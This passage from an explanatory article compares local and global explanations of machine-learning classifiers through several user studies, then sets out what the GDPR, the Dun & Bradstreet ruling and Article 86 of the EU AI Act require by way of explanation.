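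A fault or bias may affect only a few objects, so a developer who explains a handful of decisions can easily miss it. A class description is more likely to reveal it, unless someone has shortened the description by dropping rare rules. Once the developer suspects a condition, local explanations can show which decisions depend on it.

Approving a model for use means accepting its decisions about people who have not applied yet. This requires a claim about every possible object, or at least about a stated population. It also requires evidence of accuracy, which no explanation provides. Local explanations can justify refusing a model, because a single decision that depends on the wrong attribute may be enough. They cannot justify approving it, because however many sensible decisions they show, the other decisions remain unexamined.

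In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognize that a classifier shouldn't be trusted. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of each image LIME rated as important. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the images again. The fault was also visible in single images, whereas many biases show up only when one compares decisions.

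### Predicting the model's output

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) compared global explanations with a combination of global and local ones. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners whether a neural network would label each of 40 images "zebra". All participants received basic facts about the network, such as its accuracy. One group received only these facts, another also saw how much concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" generally contributed to the label, and a third saw both these global scores and scores for the image in question.

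The table gives the share of correct predictions. The last row covers the images for which fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether the image showed a zebra.

| Images | No explanation (27 people) | Global only (28 people) | Global and local (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Network right (19) | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Network wrong (11) | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| People disagreed (10) | 65% | 58% | 72% |

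Adding local explanations helped considerably overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant for images the network got wrong. Predicting the network's behavior is most valuable for these images, because people can do well on the others by assuming the network is right.

The figures for the first group are inconsistent, because 66%, 68% and 65% cannot average 69%. Weighting them by the number of images gives about 66%. So the apparent harm from global explanations, a fall from 69% to 65%, may not be real. The same calculation gives about 78% for the third group, which is still a clear advantage.

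The advantage may not mean that participants understood the network better. The local scores came from the same images whose labels participants had to predict, and measured how far each concept moved the network's output towards "zebra". For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero, which made "not zebra" an obvious guess. So participants could have inferred the answer from the scores without learning anything that would help with another image.

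The experiment had no group with only local explanations, so it cannot show how much the global explanations contributed when the two were combined. Some participants said they used the global scores to decide how much weight to give each local score. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that predicting labels for single images, many of them unusual, may be a poor test of global explanations.

A stricter test is to explain the model's classification of some objects and ask people to predict its classification of others. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for Anchors in 2018 and found that people predicted the model's behaviour on new objects more precisely and with less effort using anchors than using explanations based on weighted sums. An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, which a weighted sum does not, so users can tell whether it covers a new object. The weak results of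 GloVE's user study, described in the sixth section, suggest that being global is not enough to make an explanation useful for prediction.

People may not notice how little a local explanation has taught them about the whole model. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues gave SHAP explanations of single predictions to people without technical training, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online. Participants became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested their understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a familiar device works until they have to explain it. A's SHAP score of zero for debt could easily produce the same illusion.

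### Judging fairness and finding faults

In 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted re-arrest from the COMPAS data. Some participants saw global explanations, which described either the influence of each attribute or how outcomes differed between groups. Others saw local explanations, which either showed similar past cases or listed changes to the person's attributes that would alter the prediction. The researchers also varied whether they had processed the training data to reduce racial bias.

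The explanations that listed changes that would alter a prediction were the most effective at exposing unfair differences between individual cases, probably because they show directly when a person's prediction would be different if that person were of another race. The influence of race across the whole model does not show whose prediction depends on it. Dodge and colleagues concluded that problems with single cases and problems with the whole model may call for different styles of explanation.

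A good explanation of an unfair model should reduce trust in it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied local explanations of biased models and found that better comprehension went with lower trust. It also points out that users of local explanations have to infer broader patterns from individual examples, which is the step where Chromik's participants overestimated themselves.

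A global rule can reveal a fault that accuracy figures do not explain. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a website, from their attributes and links. It picks typical nodes of each class, has a language model write and refine a rule for the nodes that resemble each typical node, and joins the rules with "or".

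One of Armgaan and colleagues' datasets describes active and inactive users of a question-and-answer site. In the data, inactive users connect mainly to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours were also inactive. The rules still agreed with the neural network on 92% of test nodes, so the researchers examined individual inactive users and found that the network had labelled their neighbours inactive too. The network had learned the wrong pattern, which helps explain why only 68% of the users it classified as inactive were actually inactive.

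They became suspicious when they saw the rule, and found what had gone wrong by looking at the individual cases. They needed both because the rule referred to the classes the network predicted for the neighbours. Anyone who compared the rule only with the neighbours' true classes would have blamed the explanation instead of the network.

### Preference, trust and extra work

Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people whether they preferred global explanations as text or as a picture of part of the graph. Each person compared the two versions of five explanations. People chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the picture. The preference was statistically significant for four of the five explanations. For the fifth, the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple picture, and the vote was 36 to 24. This is good evidence that people dislike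 pictures of large, dense graphs, but the survey did not test whether the text helped them understand the network better.

The survey by Yuan and colleagues, whose system detects chatbots posing as customers, has a similar limitation. Thirteen people each compared two reports for each of four messages. One report listed importance scores, and the other combined a written local explanation with pictures of the words that mattered most for similar messages. The combined report won 69% of the comparisons. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the preference was stronger among people who did not know how AI models make decisions, but only by 71% to 67%. The reports differed in both content and format, so the survey doesn't show whether people preferred the combined report for its wider view of the model.

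Adding a global explanation also gives people more to read. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved understanding and kept people from trusting the model too much in some earlier studies, but increased the workload without improving performance in others. The survey suggests that the difference depends on the task. Global explanations helped with tasks such as predicting re-offending, where people cannot easily see how the data lead to the prediction. They made no difference when people could check the prediction by reading the text it came from.

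Local explanations don't always help either. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explaining single predictions had no significant effect on trust compared with showing only the model's confidence. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw both local and global explanations placed more trust in the model that was objectively more certain. They relied on the two kinds of image about equally often, which suggests that offering both lets people use whichever they find clearer. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that both are necessary.

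The type of local explanation also matters. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided on loans with the help of an AI system. They understood counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the system's output, less well than explanations based on the importance of attributes (p = 0.015). But they were deciding on other people's applications. An applicant like B can use counterfactuals to learn what to correct or change, which a loan officer may not need to know.

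### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what this phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

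The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Providing only the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. According to the commentary, a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason.

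The ruling therefore concerns the individual decision, but the explanation has to include as much of the general procedure as the person needs to understand that decision. The bank could tell B: "You have no debt, so the model considered only your employment. It rejected you because you have no stable job, and would have approved you if you had one." The first sentence describes part of the general policy, the second gives B's sufficient reason, and its last clause gives one of the two contrastive reasons.

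A sufficient reason alone may not show which data the company used, especially since one decision can have a vast number of such reasons. The globally sufficient set {E, D, H} would show this, but it could only supplement the local explanation, because B would not learn from it why the model rejected this application.

A month before the ruling, experts who assessed explanations for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, reached a similar view. Some found global SHAP scores completely unhelpful for understanding a decision. Most found local SHAP scores helpful to some degree but still had questions, and some proposed combining global and local scores.

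If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority could therefore receive a full description of the model even if the person gets only a short account of one decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the people affected consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to give a global explanation of how the model classifies everyone. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the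 same right.

*EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for organisations that use AI systems, points out that the article covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without one. This difference is smaller for credit scores, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

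Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, these rules do not apply until 2 December 2027. Because the right in Article 86 depends on this classification, it is unclear whether a rejected loan applicant can already use it.

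Some applicants may have to wait longer for an explanation. Under the amended Act, operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date have to comply only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Those who provide or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers the duty to explain, so a private bank could keep using an old, unchanged scoring model without having to explain its decisions under Article 86. If the decision was fully automated, the applicant could still demand an explanation under the GDPR.
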